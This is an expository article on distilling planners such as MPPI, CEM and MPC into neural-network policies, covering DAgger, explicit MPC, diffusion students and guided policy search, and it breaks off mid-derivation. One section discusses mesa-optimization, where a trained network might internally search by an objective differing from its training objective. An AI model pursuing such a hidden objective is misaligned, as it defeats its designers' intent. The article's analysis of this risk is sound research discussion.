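# Distilling sampling-based planners into policies, and where the optimization then resides

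## Planners, policies and the places where optimization can happen

In machine learning, distillation means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be a planner, which generates candidate actions or plans each time it has to act, scores them with a model of the world, and acts on the best one or on a weighted mix. Such planners control robots and play board games. They tend to act well but run slowly, because they repeat the search at every decision. A neural network trained on a planner's choices skips that search and produces an action in a single pass.

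A sampling-based planner compares alternatives and keeps the good ones, in readable code. The policy distilled from it produces much the same actions, but its computation is encoded in numerical weights, so it is less obvious whether it also compares alternatives. All of the comparison may have ended with training, or some of it may continue inside the network. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a network that runs its own search could be searching for something its designers never specified.

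### States, actions, costs and policies

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, drove a one-fifth-scale car at speed around a dirt track, and their set-up contains everything a planning problem needs. The *state* describes the current situation: seven numbers for the car's position, heading, roll, forward and sideways speed and rate of turn. The *action* is whatever the controller can set, in this case steering and throttle. A *model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state; the researchers fitted theirs to thirty minutes of human driving. The *cost* is a number that rises with the things the designers want to avoid, such as leaving the track. (Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually speaks of reward, which is cost with the sign reversed.)

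A *policy* is a function from the state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In most modern work it is a neural network. *Run time* is the moment when a finished system chooses an action, as opposed to training.

### Four planners

Many planners fit within model predictive control (MPC). From the current state, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost over a short horizon. It executes the first action, measures the resulting state, and solves the problem again from there. Replanning corrects for disturbances and for errors in the model. These errors can be serious when the model is a trained network. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) plans with a network that predicts compressed versions of camera images, and its errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the last. The controller therefore executes only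 the first few planned actions before replanning. MPC does not specify how to find a good action sequence.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, introduced, finds one by sampling. The planner starts from a current plan, adds random noise to make many variants, simulates each variant with the model and totals its cost *S*. Every variant *i* then gets a weight that falls exponentially with cost:

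$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-S_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-S_j/\lambda)}$$

The new plan is the weighted average of the variants. The temperature, a constant λ, sets how strongly the average favors low-cost variants. Near zero, the lowest-cost variant gets almost all the weight, and at high values the result approaches a plain average. The controller sends the first action to the motors and shifts the rest of the plan forward one step to start the next round. This takes a lot of computation. In the car, sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, forty times a second, requires about 4.8 million calls to the vehicle model every second.

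In a toy example with three sampled plans and a temperature of 1, the first action of each plan is a steering command.

| Plan | Cost | exp(−cost) | Weight | First action | Weight × action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.122 |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | −0.1 | −0.009 |

The planner steers with the sum of the last column, about 0.25, a command that none of the three plans contained. If a student trains on this decision, its training example contains only the state and the number 0.25, without the plans or their costs. Many other sets of plans and costs would have produced the same number, so the example is not enough to determine which search the planner ran.

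The cross-entropy method (CEM) replaces the graded weights with a cutoff, giving equal weight to every plan that passes it. It samples plans from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, keeps the lowest-cost ones as an elite, fits a new Gaussian to them, and repeats. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives the best 10 out of 100 as an example. With an elite of two, the toy planner above would move its average first action to 0.35, halfway between plans A and B, even though B has twice the cost of A. Williams and colleagues consider this equal weighting a weakness, but it need not matter much in practice. On a simulated navigation task with two rooms, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, measured 97% success with MPPI and 96%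 with CEM, a difference within the margin of error. Their MPPI also selects an elite before weighting it, which makes the two methods more similar.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits games, where the choices are discrete moves rather than continuous quantities like steering. It grows a tree whose branches are possible continuations of the game. Each pass starts at the current position, mostly follows branches that have scored well so far, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update the scores along the path. Promising branches collect the most visits. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, stresses that the planner grows this tree while choosing a single move. More computing time allows a deeper search.

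Planners often yield a distribution over actions as well as a single choice. MPPI ends with an average plan and a spread around it, and the visit counts of MCTS translate into a probability for each move. A student can train on the whole distribution, but then the training needs a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\right]$$

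The average runs over actions drawn from *P*, so swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result. Suppose a planner passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, and a student always goes left. With the planner as *P*, the divergence is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to something the planner does. With the student as *P*, it is log 2 (about 0.69). For a student that divides its probability evenly among left, right and straight ahead, the divergence is 0.41 with the planner as *P* and infinite with the student as *P*, because the planner never drives into the obstacle. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) fits networks to an MPPI planner in both directions, using the usual names forward KL (planner as *P*) and reverse KL (student as *P*). Forward KL pushes a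 student to cover everything the planner does, while reverse KL lets it copy just one of the planner's behaviors, provided it does nothing the planner never does.

### Behaviour cloning and its correction

The simplest way to distil a planner is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the planner, record each state it visits and the action it chose there, and train a network to predict the action from the state.

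The network is trained on states the planner visits, but in use it must act in states that its own actions lead to. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the planner's line, where there is little training data, so the next error is likely to be larger and the car drifts further. Statisticians call this change in inputs between training and use covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the extra cost. If the student disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, and each step costs at most 1, then over *T* steps the student can incur up to *T*²ε more cost than the teacher. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 units of extra cost, compared with 0.1 if the errors only added up. The quadratic figure is a worst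 case, but some problems reach it.

One experiment distilled a near-optimal planner for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* into a policy. The planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the policy received features of the screen image. After behaviour cloning, the policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so the data contained no examples of what to do right next to a wall, and adding more of the planner's runs did not help.

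Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes where the training states come from:

1. Train a student on the planner's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the planner what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

Mario now gets stuck during training, so the planner can demonstrate how to get free and the next student can learn it. With its best setting, DAgger carried Mario an average of 3,030 units along stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The theoretical guarantee also improves, with the extra cost now growing as *uT*ε plus a constant, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. This helps only where mistakes are recoverable. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is of the order of *T*, and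 the extra cost again grows quadratically with *T*.

A planner is a convenient teacher for this procedure because it can start from any state and be queried as often as needed. Kumar (2022), in *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks*, tried both methods on a simulated bicycle-like robot under MPC. Networks cloned from 400,000 and 800,000 data points tracked the controller closely from familiar starting positions but failed from positions outside that range. DAgger began with 40,000 training points, added 8,000 in each of ten rounds, and produced a network that handled both. This is one small simulation, but the cloned networks failed in the way the theory predicts. Each query to the planner requires another complete planning run, so DAgger produces a better network by doing more search during training.

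### Direct and amortized optimization

The planner and the student stand for two general ways of getting a good answer. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a family of problems indexed by a context *x*. In control, *x* is the state, *y* is an action or plan, and *f*(*y*; *x*) is its cost. Direct optimization solves the problem at hand:

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x)$$

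Amortized optimization searches for something else, namely the parameters θ of a function ŷ that maps any context straight to an answer. The training can take either of two forms:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\| y^\star(x) - \hat y_\theta(x)\big\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, f\big(\hat y_\theta(x);x\big)$$

The formula on the left is regression onto known solutions, which in control is called behaviour cloning. The formula on the right uses no teacher and adjusts the function until its outputs score well on the objective itself. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where a cost is spread over time. Here, the computation done once in training is spread over every later use. Amos gives an example from image modelling in which a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality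 takes 8 seconds.

Distillation by regression typically trains the student to minimize squared error, which measures how far its answer is from the planner's but not how much the difference matters. Steering ten centimetres too far left may be harmless on an open straight and fatal beside a wall, yet the squared error is the same. Regression also handles problems with several good solutions badly. If the planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the student minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the two, which causes a collision.

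After training, the student in its basic form never evaluates the objective *f* again, and Amos calls such a model fully amortized. Semi-amortized models still use the objective when they produce an answer, typically to improve a first guess over several steps, so designs range from pure search to pure recall. Conjecture, whose essay brought the distinction into writing on AI alignment, expects the two extremes to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. A direct optimizer keeps finding better answers when given more computing time, including ones unlike any it has produced before, while an amortized optimizer is limited by how well it generalizes from past solutions. The contrast is sharpest for chess, where the rules are a perfect model. A planner whose model is a trained network can fail in unfamiliar states for the same reason the student does.

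### Optimized systems and optimizers

Amortization describes how a network was made but leaves open what the network does when it runs. The standard vocabulary for that question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A planner is an optimizer by this definition. So is a training algorithm, which searches through possible network weights and is called the base optimizer. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. The safety worry is that this objective can differ from the one used in training.

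"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. A cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no search and has no objective. The optimizer was the person who designed it by searching through possible shapes until one worked. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good results alone cannot establish that it is one.

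A planner and a student that copies it perfectly compute the same function. Given the toy state above, both output 0.25. One student might do this through a learned association between features of the state and steering angles. Another might generate a few candidate plans within its layers, score them and mix them. Both would meet the training objective, which only measures how closely the student matches the planner's outputs. Sometimes a student's structure is simple enough to rule out search. The *Super Mario Bros.* student consisted of four linear classifiers, each of which multiplies features by weights and adds up the results, so it could not have run a search. Large neural networks can implement more elaborate procedures, but researchers disagree about whether distillation tends to produce them.

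### Three places

In a system built from a planner and a network, optimization can happen during training, in the network's own computation, or in a planner that calls the network.

When the teacher is a planner, training involves two kinds of search. The planner searches for good actions to use as targets, and the learning algorithm searches for weights that reproduce them. Both searches end before run time. In behaviour cloning and DAgger, the policy benefits from them without repeating either in its original form.

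The network's own computation is the hardest place to inspect. It is a strong claim to say that a network searches internally, meaning that it generates several candidates, evaluates them and selects among them between input and output. A network can also use look-ahead, where it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, without comparing alternatives. Evidence of look-ahead is therefore not enough to show search.

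A planner outside the network is ordinary code that runs at every decision. In LeWorldModel, the network only predicts what would follow from a given sequence of actions, and CEM chooses the sequence. In other systems, such as AlphaGo, the network proposes moves and estimates the value of positions, and the tree search uses both. The network in these systems can also act alone, so we can switch the planner off and measure how much worse the system does. If this drop, the planner-policy gap, is large, search at run time still contributes a good deal. A small gap means that the network can do without the planner on the tasks tested, but it doesn't show whether the network searches internally.

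## Model predictive control replaced by a precomputed function

When an MPC problem has linear dynamics, a cost that is quadratic in the states and actions, and linear constraints such as steering limits, engineers can compute the planner's answer for every possible state in advance. This approach, called explicit MPC, yields a function from state to action. In small cases, we can write that function out in full and see that it involves no search.

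### The smallest example

Suppose the state is a single number *x*, and an action *u* moves it to *x*′ = *x* + *u*. The planner looks one step ahead and solves

$$\min_u \; u^2 + 1.618\,(x+u)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le u \le 1$$

The first term penalizes effort, and the second penalizes distance from zero after the move. (With a weight of 1.618, the one-step plan gives the same action as minimizing *x*² + *u*² summed over an unlimited future, as long as the limits on *u* don't interfere.)

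The derivative of the cost with respect to *u*, 2*u* + 3.236(*x* + *u*), is zero at *u* = −0.618*x*, which is the best action if there are no limits. The cost is a U-shaped curve in *u*, so when this value falls outside the limits, the best allowed action is the nearer limit. The planner therefore returns −0.618*x*, clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

A small neural network can compute the same thing. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output relu(*a*) = max(0, *a*). With *z* = −0.618*x*, the planner's answer is

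$$u = \mathrm{relu}(z+1) - \mathrm{relu}(z-1) - 1$$

| State *x* | *z* | relu(*z* + 1) | relu(*z* − 1) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.854 | 2.854 | 0.854 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.618 | 0.382 | 0 | −0.618 |
| 3 | −1.854 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

This network has two hidden units and outputs the same action as the optimizer at every state. It does so without generating other candidate actions, predicting *x*′ or evaluating the cost. The cost is reflected only in the number 0.618, which is 1.618 divided by 2.618.

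This two-unit network does no search, but a deeper network could produce almost the same outputs by improving a tentative answer at run time, which is a form of optimization. It could start from *u* = 0 and repeatedly replace *u* with 0.476*u* − 0.324*x*, using ReLUs to clip the result to the limits. Each repetition is a step downhill on the planner's cost, and ten bring the answer to within 0.001 of the optimum.

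### Many regions, and networks that approximate them

Longer plans with more variables give the same kind of answer. If we knew which constraints the best plan pushes against, we could treat them as equations, and setting the derivatives to zero would leave only linear equations to solve. The solution is an affine function of the state, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Each combination of active constraints applies in its own flat-sided region of the state space, so the whole controller is piecewise affine:

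$$u = K_i x + g_i \quad \text{if } x \text{ lies in region } i$$

The toy problem has three regions, one for each limit and one in the middle where neither limit matters. At run time, the controller checks the current state against the region boundaries to find which region contains it, then applies that region's formula without comparing actions.

The drawback is the size of the table, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, computed the regions for two small systems with four state variables each. Two masses connected by springs needed 2,317 regions at a horizon of seven steps, and a pendulum balanced on a cart needed 1,638 at ten steps. A search tree can speed up the lookup by testing one boundary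 at a time, but the standard software could not build the trees for these systems at horizons of three steps or more.

Karg and Lucia also proved that ReLU networks can represent such a controller exactly. Any continuous piecewise-affine function is the difference of two convex functions, each the maximum of several affine functions. A ReLU network can compute each maximum with one layer per affine function. The two-unit network above is a difference of two such maxima, since relu(*z* + 1) is the maximum of 0 and *z* + 1, and relu(*z* − 1) + 1 is the maximum of 1 and *z*. The depth in the proof grows with the number of affine pieces, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a smaller controller.

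Deep networks may save memory because the number of regions they can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights grows only linearly. For a system with two state variables, adding a layer of ten units requires 110 more stored numbers and multiplies the guaranteed maximum number of regions by at least 25. Engineers solve the planning problem at many sampled states and train a fairly small network on the solutions by regression. Karg and Lucia used 25,952 samples for the masses and 88,341 for the pendulum. In the table below, settling time is how long the controller takes to bring the system to rest at its target, relative to the exact controller's time.

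| Controller | Masses: memory | Masses: settling time | Pendulum: memory | Pendulum: settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table of regions | 691.9 kB | 1.000 | 444.7 kB | 1.000 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 1.93 kB | 1.015 | 4.77 kB | 1.038 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 kB | 1.125 | 5.63 kB | 1.060 |
| Cubic polynomial | 2.00 kB | 1.407 | 2.00 kB | 2.276 |

The six-layer network for the masses has 36 hidden units and 247 weights and biases. That gives it little capacity to simulate and score seven-step plans, though nobody has inspected it the way we can inspect the two-unit network.

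*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) cites a 2013 theorem in the opposite direction. Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros showed that every continuous piecewise-affine function is the solution of some linear optimization problem that takes the function's input as a parameter. Every ReLU network computes such a function. We can therefore describe any ReLU network as if it were solving an optimization problem, whatever it does internally, so this description alone is not evidence of search.

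### What happens to the constraints

The exact table respects the planner's constraints because it returns the same actions as the planner, but an approximate network can violate them. Clipping the network's output enforces limits on the action. Limits on the state are harder to enforce, because an action that is harmless now can lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable.

Karg and Lucia's repair starts with a safe set of states. From each state in the set, at least one allowed action keeps the next state in the set. At run time, a small optimization changes the network's action as little as possible while meeting this condition. This puts an optimizer back into the controller, but it covers only one step and ignores the planner's objective.

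When safe sets are hard to compute, the alternative is statistical testing. For the two masses, simulations gave a set of starting states covering 70.5% of those the exact controller handles. From that set, the network stays within the limits with probability at least 98.5%, at confidence above 99.9%. A looser boundary covered 98.3% of the states but lowered the guaranteed probability to 96.9%. *PlanNetX* (Hoffmann, Fernandez Clausen and colleagues, 2024) cites a stricter result from Schwan and colleagues, who compute an upper bound on how far a network's output can be from the planner's.

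### Students of MPC in simulation and on hardware

Small errors at each step can still add up to a large one. *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues, 2022) compared behaviour cloning with training on states that the student itself reaches, using simulated linear systems that drift away from the target unless the controller corrects them. Its method, forward training, fits a separate network for each time step, using the states that the earlier networks reach. With three state variables, forward training had less than 1.2 times the planner's cost, while cloning had more than 40 times. With five variables, forward training stayed below 1.13 times the planner's cost after 450 demonstrations, while cloning was above 240 times after 900. The two methods differed little on several systems with two variables.

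They also reduced how much the policy had to learn. Close to the target, no constraint is active and the planner's output is a single linear formula that engineers can compute directly, as in the middle region of the toy problem. A version that switched to this formula after 12 steps came within about 3.4% of the planner's cost using 180 demonstrations, whereas forward training without the switch had about 35 times the planner's cost after 210 demonstrations.

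The same problem appears on real vehicles. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a network to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. The teacher was an MPC planner with satellite positioning and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. It planned two seconds ahead, fifty times a second, by repeatedly improving one trajectory rather than sampling many. The student had about ten million parameters and received only camera images and wheel speeds, from sensors costing less than $500. It therefore had to learn both how to steer and how to extract the relevant facts about the car's position from images.

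The team compared cloning with DAgger on equal amounts of data. They ran each student three times, with a target of one minute of driving. With 12,000 training examples, the cloned student completed 69% of the target time on average before crashing. The DAgger student completed all of it at 6.07 metres per second, close to the teacher's 6.05. A student cloned from 3,000 examples also finished, but at 4.97 metres per second. Three runs per student is a small sample, though the DAgger students finished every run.

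One way to avoid most of DAgger's extra planning runs is to use a teacher that plans for disturbances. *Robust tube MPC* computes a plan together with a tube around it, the set of states into which bounded disturbances such as gusts could push the robot. A simple feedback rule keeps the robot inside the tube. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, drew extra training states from the tube and used the rule to label them:

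$$u^{+} = u^{*} + K(x^{+} - x^{*})$$

Here *x*\* and *u*\* come from the plan, *x*⁺ is the extra state, *u*⁺ is its label and *K* is a fixed matrix. Computing each label takes a multiplication and an addition instead of a new planning run. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, extended the method to nonlinear dynamics and taught a small multirotor aircraft to flip. Training took two demonstrations and less than 100 seconds, and the network then computed each action in 15 microseconds on average on the onboard processor. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) applies a similar method to an insect-sized robot, using a network with two hidden layers of 8 to 128 units each. Training begins with one demonstration and 100 to 200 extra samples per time step, followed by fine-tuning on about ten more demonstrations.

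In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) distilled a planner that was far too slow for its task. The planner swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm in the shortest possible time, and in the worst case it needs 733 milliseconds to compute one action. The student needs less than one millisecond on a graphics processor. From 1,000 random starting states, both controllers succeeded in 91.5% of cases, only the student succeeded in 4.2%, and only the planner succeeded in 4.3%. The student usually took longer to reach the target, with a median of 1.62 seconds against the planner's 1.35, but it was sometimes faster. It can be faster without doing any search, because the planner sometimes returns a poor solution and a student fitted to many solutions can avoid copying it.

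This student has a second output that estimates the time left until the pendulum reaches its target. The estimate should fall by one time step at each step. Where it doesn't, the training procedure collects new demonstrations from the planner. This method used less than half as much training data as DAgger. The second output is an estimate of how good the current state is, but the controller never uses it to compare actions.

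### Left or right

In the linear problems above, the objective is convex and the best plan is unique. But with an obstacle, there may be a good path on either side. Many planning algorithms improve an initial guess until no small change helps, so which side the path takes can depend on that guess. The training data then contain different solutions for nearly identical states.

A student trained by regression averages these answers. Suppose the planner steers to −1 half the time and to +1 the other half. A student that always outputs −1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, while one that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. Regression therefore trains the student to drive into the obstacle instead of taking either safe route, and more data of the same kind won't change that. De Baecke and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to slower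 solutions, but this doesn't help when two routes are equally fast.

A generative student learns the distribution of answers and draws one from it. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to remove noise added to plans. At run time, the model turns random noise into a plan in five steps. Different starting noise can lead to different routes, but each plan tends to follow just one.

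The researchers tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, which can usually reach a target in several ways. In 8,750 simulated trials, the planner succeeded 93.2% of the time, a regression student 10.3% and the diffusion student 95.8%. On the real arm, the figures were 87.8%, 12.9% and 93.0%. The diffusion student could outperform the planner partly because the researchers had removed failed plans from its training data.

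Sampling can make the arm start on one route and switch to another a few milliseconds later. Without a correction, the motion was too jerky to try on the real arm. The researchers pulled each new sample towards the previous command and stopped adding noise in the last denoising steps, which together reduced switching from 3.00% to 0.01%. The student was also less reliable than the planner near obstacles. With a tolerance of 1% of the obstacle's radius, it avoided the obstacle in 88.5% of simulated trials, compared with 80.3% for regression and 100% for the planner.

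Drawing 100 plans and choosing one that avoided the obstacle raised the figure to 95.1%. In the earlier test without an obstacle, choosing the plan that scored best under the original planner's objective raised success from 95.8% to 97.5%. A system that scores candidate plans and acts on the best is a planner again, with a trained network supplying good candidates. It takes about 4.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 48 for the original planner.

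*Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) moves the long look-ahead into training but still compares actions at run time. Its controller samples actions and averages them with MPPI weights, looking only one step ahead. Ordinarily that would work badly, because a good next step can lead to a bad position later. Training therefore adjusts the sampling distribution, the one-step cost and the temperature so that the controller's choices do well over a long horizon. The weight of 1.618 does the same for the one-step planner in the toy problem.

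### Changing the task afterwards

A planner's output changes as soon as someone edits its cost or model. If we raise the weight in the toy problem from 1.618 to 4, the planner's output away from the limits changes from −0.618*x* to −0.8*x*. If the motor loses half its strength, so that *x*′ = *x* + 0.5*u*, the best response under the original cost becomes −0.576*x*. The two-unit network still outputs −0.618*x* in both cases.

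We could correct this network by hand because we derived its formula, but we could not have done so from its weights alone, since a planner with the weaker motor and a weight of 1.789 would produce exactly the same function. The pendulum network has roughly half a million parameters, and no single one corresponds to the cost or to the length of the arm. De Baecke and colleagues state that changing the planner's settings requires generating new data and retraining from scratch. They add a simple feedback controller that corrects for small differences between the model and the real machine. The controller improves robustness, but it steers the machine back towards the behaviour the network has already learned and doesn't compute a new optimum.

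Designers can preserve some flexibility by making the things they expect to change inputs to the network. Hoffmann and colleagues' network for controlling a car's speed receives the current speed limit, the next one and the place where it changes. It learned from 100,000 solved planning problems in which these values varied. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) adds the navigation command as an input during training, because cars trained by ordinary imitation could follow a road but could not take a particular turn on request. Such networks can adjust only to the kinds of change their designers anticipated. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) still list adaptation to changed parameters, constraint satisfaction and multiple solutions among the research questions for networks that imitate MPC, and they count only a few applications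 on hardware.

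## Guided policy search: robots trained by trajectory optimizers

In the previous section, the planner acted as a fixed teacher, and if the network could not reproduce its choices, engineers could collect more data or enlarge the network. Guided policy search, a family of methods that began in 2013, also adjusts the teacher. The network trains on the teacher's behaviour, and then the teacher's optimizer runs again with a penalty for behaviour that the network fails to reproduce.

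### Searching over trajectories instead of weights

Reinforcement learning can train a network without a teacher, by varying the robot's behaviour at random and adjusting the weights to make low-cost outcomes more likely. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) reports that practical uses of this approach on real robots were typically limited to policies with about a hundred parameters. Random variation rarely finds a way to do a complicated task, and every attempt takes robot time.

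A trajectory optimizer has an easier problem because it only has to find one good trajectory from one known starting position. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the optimizer uses a model of the dynamics to work out which changes would lower the cost. The solution only works for that starting position and states close to the trajectory, so guided policy search solves the task from several starting positions and trains one network on all the solutions.

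*Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization* compares two versions of guided policy search that Levine and Koltun published in 2013. The original trained the network by reinforcement learning on a mix of samples from an optimized trajectory and the network's own attempts. It weighted each sample by how likely the network was to produce it, so a trajectory that the network could not reproduce had almost no influence. The newer version trained the network by supervised learning and reran the optimizer at every iteration, with a penalty for actions that the current network was unlikely to take.

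The difference mattered most for small networks. On a simulated two-legged walker, a network with ten hidden units learned to walk with the original method, but one with five did not, because it could not reproduce the optimized walk. The newer method found a modified walk that the five-unit network could reproduce. DAgger did poorly when it used the same optimizer as the teacher. Its early students strayed far from the optimized trajectory, where the teacher's controller was no longer accurate and made large, harmful corrections. An MPC planner is less prone to this problem because it replans from whatever state the student reaches.

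### One iteration

Levine and Koltun (2014), in *Learning Complex Neural Network Policies with Trajectory Optimization*, treated the whole problem as an optimization over trajectory distributions. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, write it like this:

$$\min_{p,\,\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(x_t,u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(u_t\mid x_t)=\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\ \text{ for all } x_t,u_t,t$$

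Here *p* is the teacher, π with weights θ is the student, and ℓ is the cost of taking action *u* in state *x*. The cost is computed on the teacher's trajectories, and the student appears only in the constraint. When the constraint holds exactly, the two behave identically, so they have the same cost. Until then, the algorithm lets them differ but penalizes the difference, so it can use a separate method for each.

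The teacher consists of several local controllers, one for each starting position. Each sets the action to a linear function of the state plus some noise, with different coefficients at every time step. Such a controller can put a cap on a bottle, but only if the bottle is roughly where it was during training. In the version that Levine and colleagues used on a real robot, an iteration runs as follows:

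1. Run each local controller on the robot, recording the full state, the camera images and the actions.
2. Fit a linear model of the dynamics around each controller's trajectories. Levine and Abbeel, in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, introduced this step, which removes the need for a model of the robot in advance.
3. Improve each controller under its fitted model. The objective is the task cost plus a penalty on the KL divergence from the student. A second limit keeps the new controller close to the old one, since the model is only accurate near the recorded data.
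4. Train the student by supervised learning to produce the controllers' actions from its own inputs.
5. Adjust the penalty. At time steps where teacher and student disagree more than average, double its weight. Where they disagree far less than average, halve it.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat several times before the robot collects new data. Both objectives also include a term that grows while the student's average action keeps differing from the teacher's in the same direction, which pushes the two together. The penalty's weight has to start small (it was initially 0.01) because raising it too fast forces the teacher and student to agree before the teacher has found good behaviour.

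### What the teacher gives up

Suppose a student cannot tell two situations, A and B, apart, so it has to take the same action *u* in both. The cost is (*u* − 1)² in A and 4(*u* + 1)² in B. The teacher can tell them apart, so it chooses 1 in A and −1 in B, and its cost is zero in both. A student trained on these actions by ordinary regression outputs their average, 0, which costs 1 in A and 4 in B.

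We now add a penalty to the teacher's cost, equal to a weight times the squared difference between its action and the student's. For Gaussian distributions with the same fixed variance, the KL divergence is proportional to this squared difference. We then alternate between solving for the teacher's two actions and averaging them to get the student's, until the actions stop changing.

| Penalty weight | Teacher in A | Teacher in B | Student | Teacher's total cost | Student's total cost |
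|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.85 | −0.23 | 0.47 | 3.88 |
| 10 | −0.38 | −0.66 | −0.52 | 2.38 | 3.23 |
| 100 | −0.57 | −0.61 | −0.59 | 3.10 | 3.20 |

As the weight grows, the teacher's actions in both situations approach −0.6, which is not the best action in either. The teacher's cost rises from 0 to 3.1, while the student's falls from 5 to 3.2, the lowest total that any single action can achieve. The student's inability to distinguish A from B has changed the optimizer's solution. With DAgger, the teacher would keep returning 1 and −1 however often the algorithm queried it, and a student trained by regression would stay at 0.

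Guided policy search also weights the student's errors by how steeply the teacher's expected future cost rises around its chosen action. Plain regression treats harmless and harmful errors of the same size alike. In the toy problem, these weights alone would give −0.6 from the original teacher, because the costs are exactly quadratic. Real costs are only roughly quadratic, and only near the teacher's trajectory.

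Sometimes no compromise between the teacher's original actions works. Levine and colleagues simulated an arm that had to put a peg in a slot, and gave the network only the arm's joint angles and velocities. Aiming halfway between two possible slot positions would miss both. After training on four positions, the network moved the peg along the surface until it found the slot, and it also succeeded with four new positions. This physical search doesn't require the network to compare plans internally, because a fixed rule from joint angles to motor commands can produce a sweeping motion.

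### Mirror descent and its error bound

Montgomery and Levine showed that guided policy search approximates mirror descent, an established method for optimization under constraints. It alternates between two steps:

$$p^{k}\leftarrow\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\sum_t \ell(x_t,u_t)\right]\ \text{ subject to }\ D(p,\pi^{k})\le\epsilon$$

$$\pi^{k+1}\leftarrow\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ D(p^{k},\pi)$$

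The teacher starts from the student's current behaviour and moves towards lower cost by a distance of at most ε, measured by *D* (here the KL divergence). This may lead outside Π, the set of behaviours that the network can represent, so supervised learning then finds the closest behaviour inside the set. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and supervised learning that always finds the best fit, this procedure is exactly mirror descent, and the student improves steadily from one iteration to the next. A simpler algorithm built on this basis replaces the adjustable penalties with the single limit ε.

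With a neural network and nonlinear dynamics, the supervised step only finds an approximation. The researchers bound the damage, writing *J* for total expected cost:

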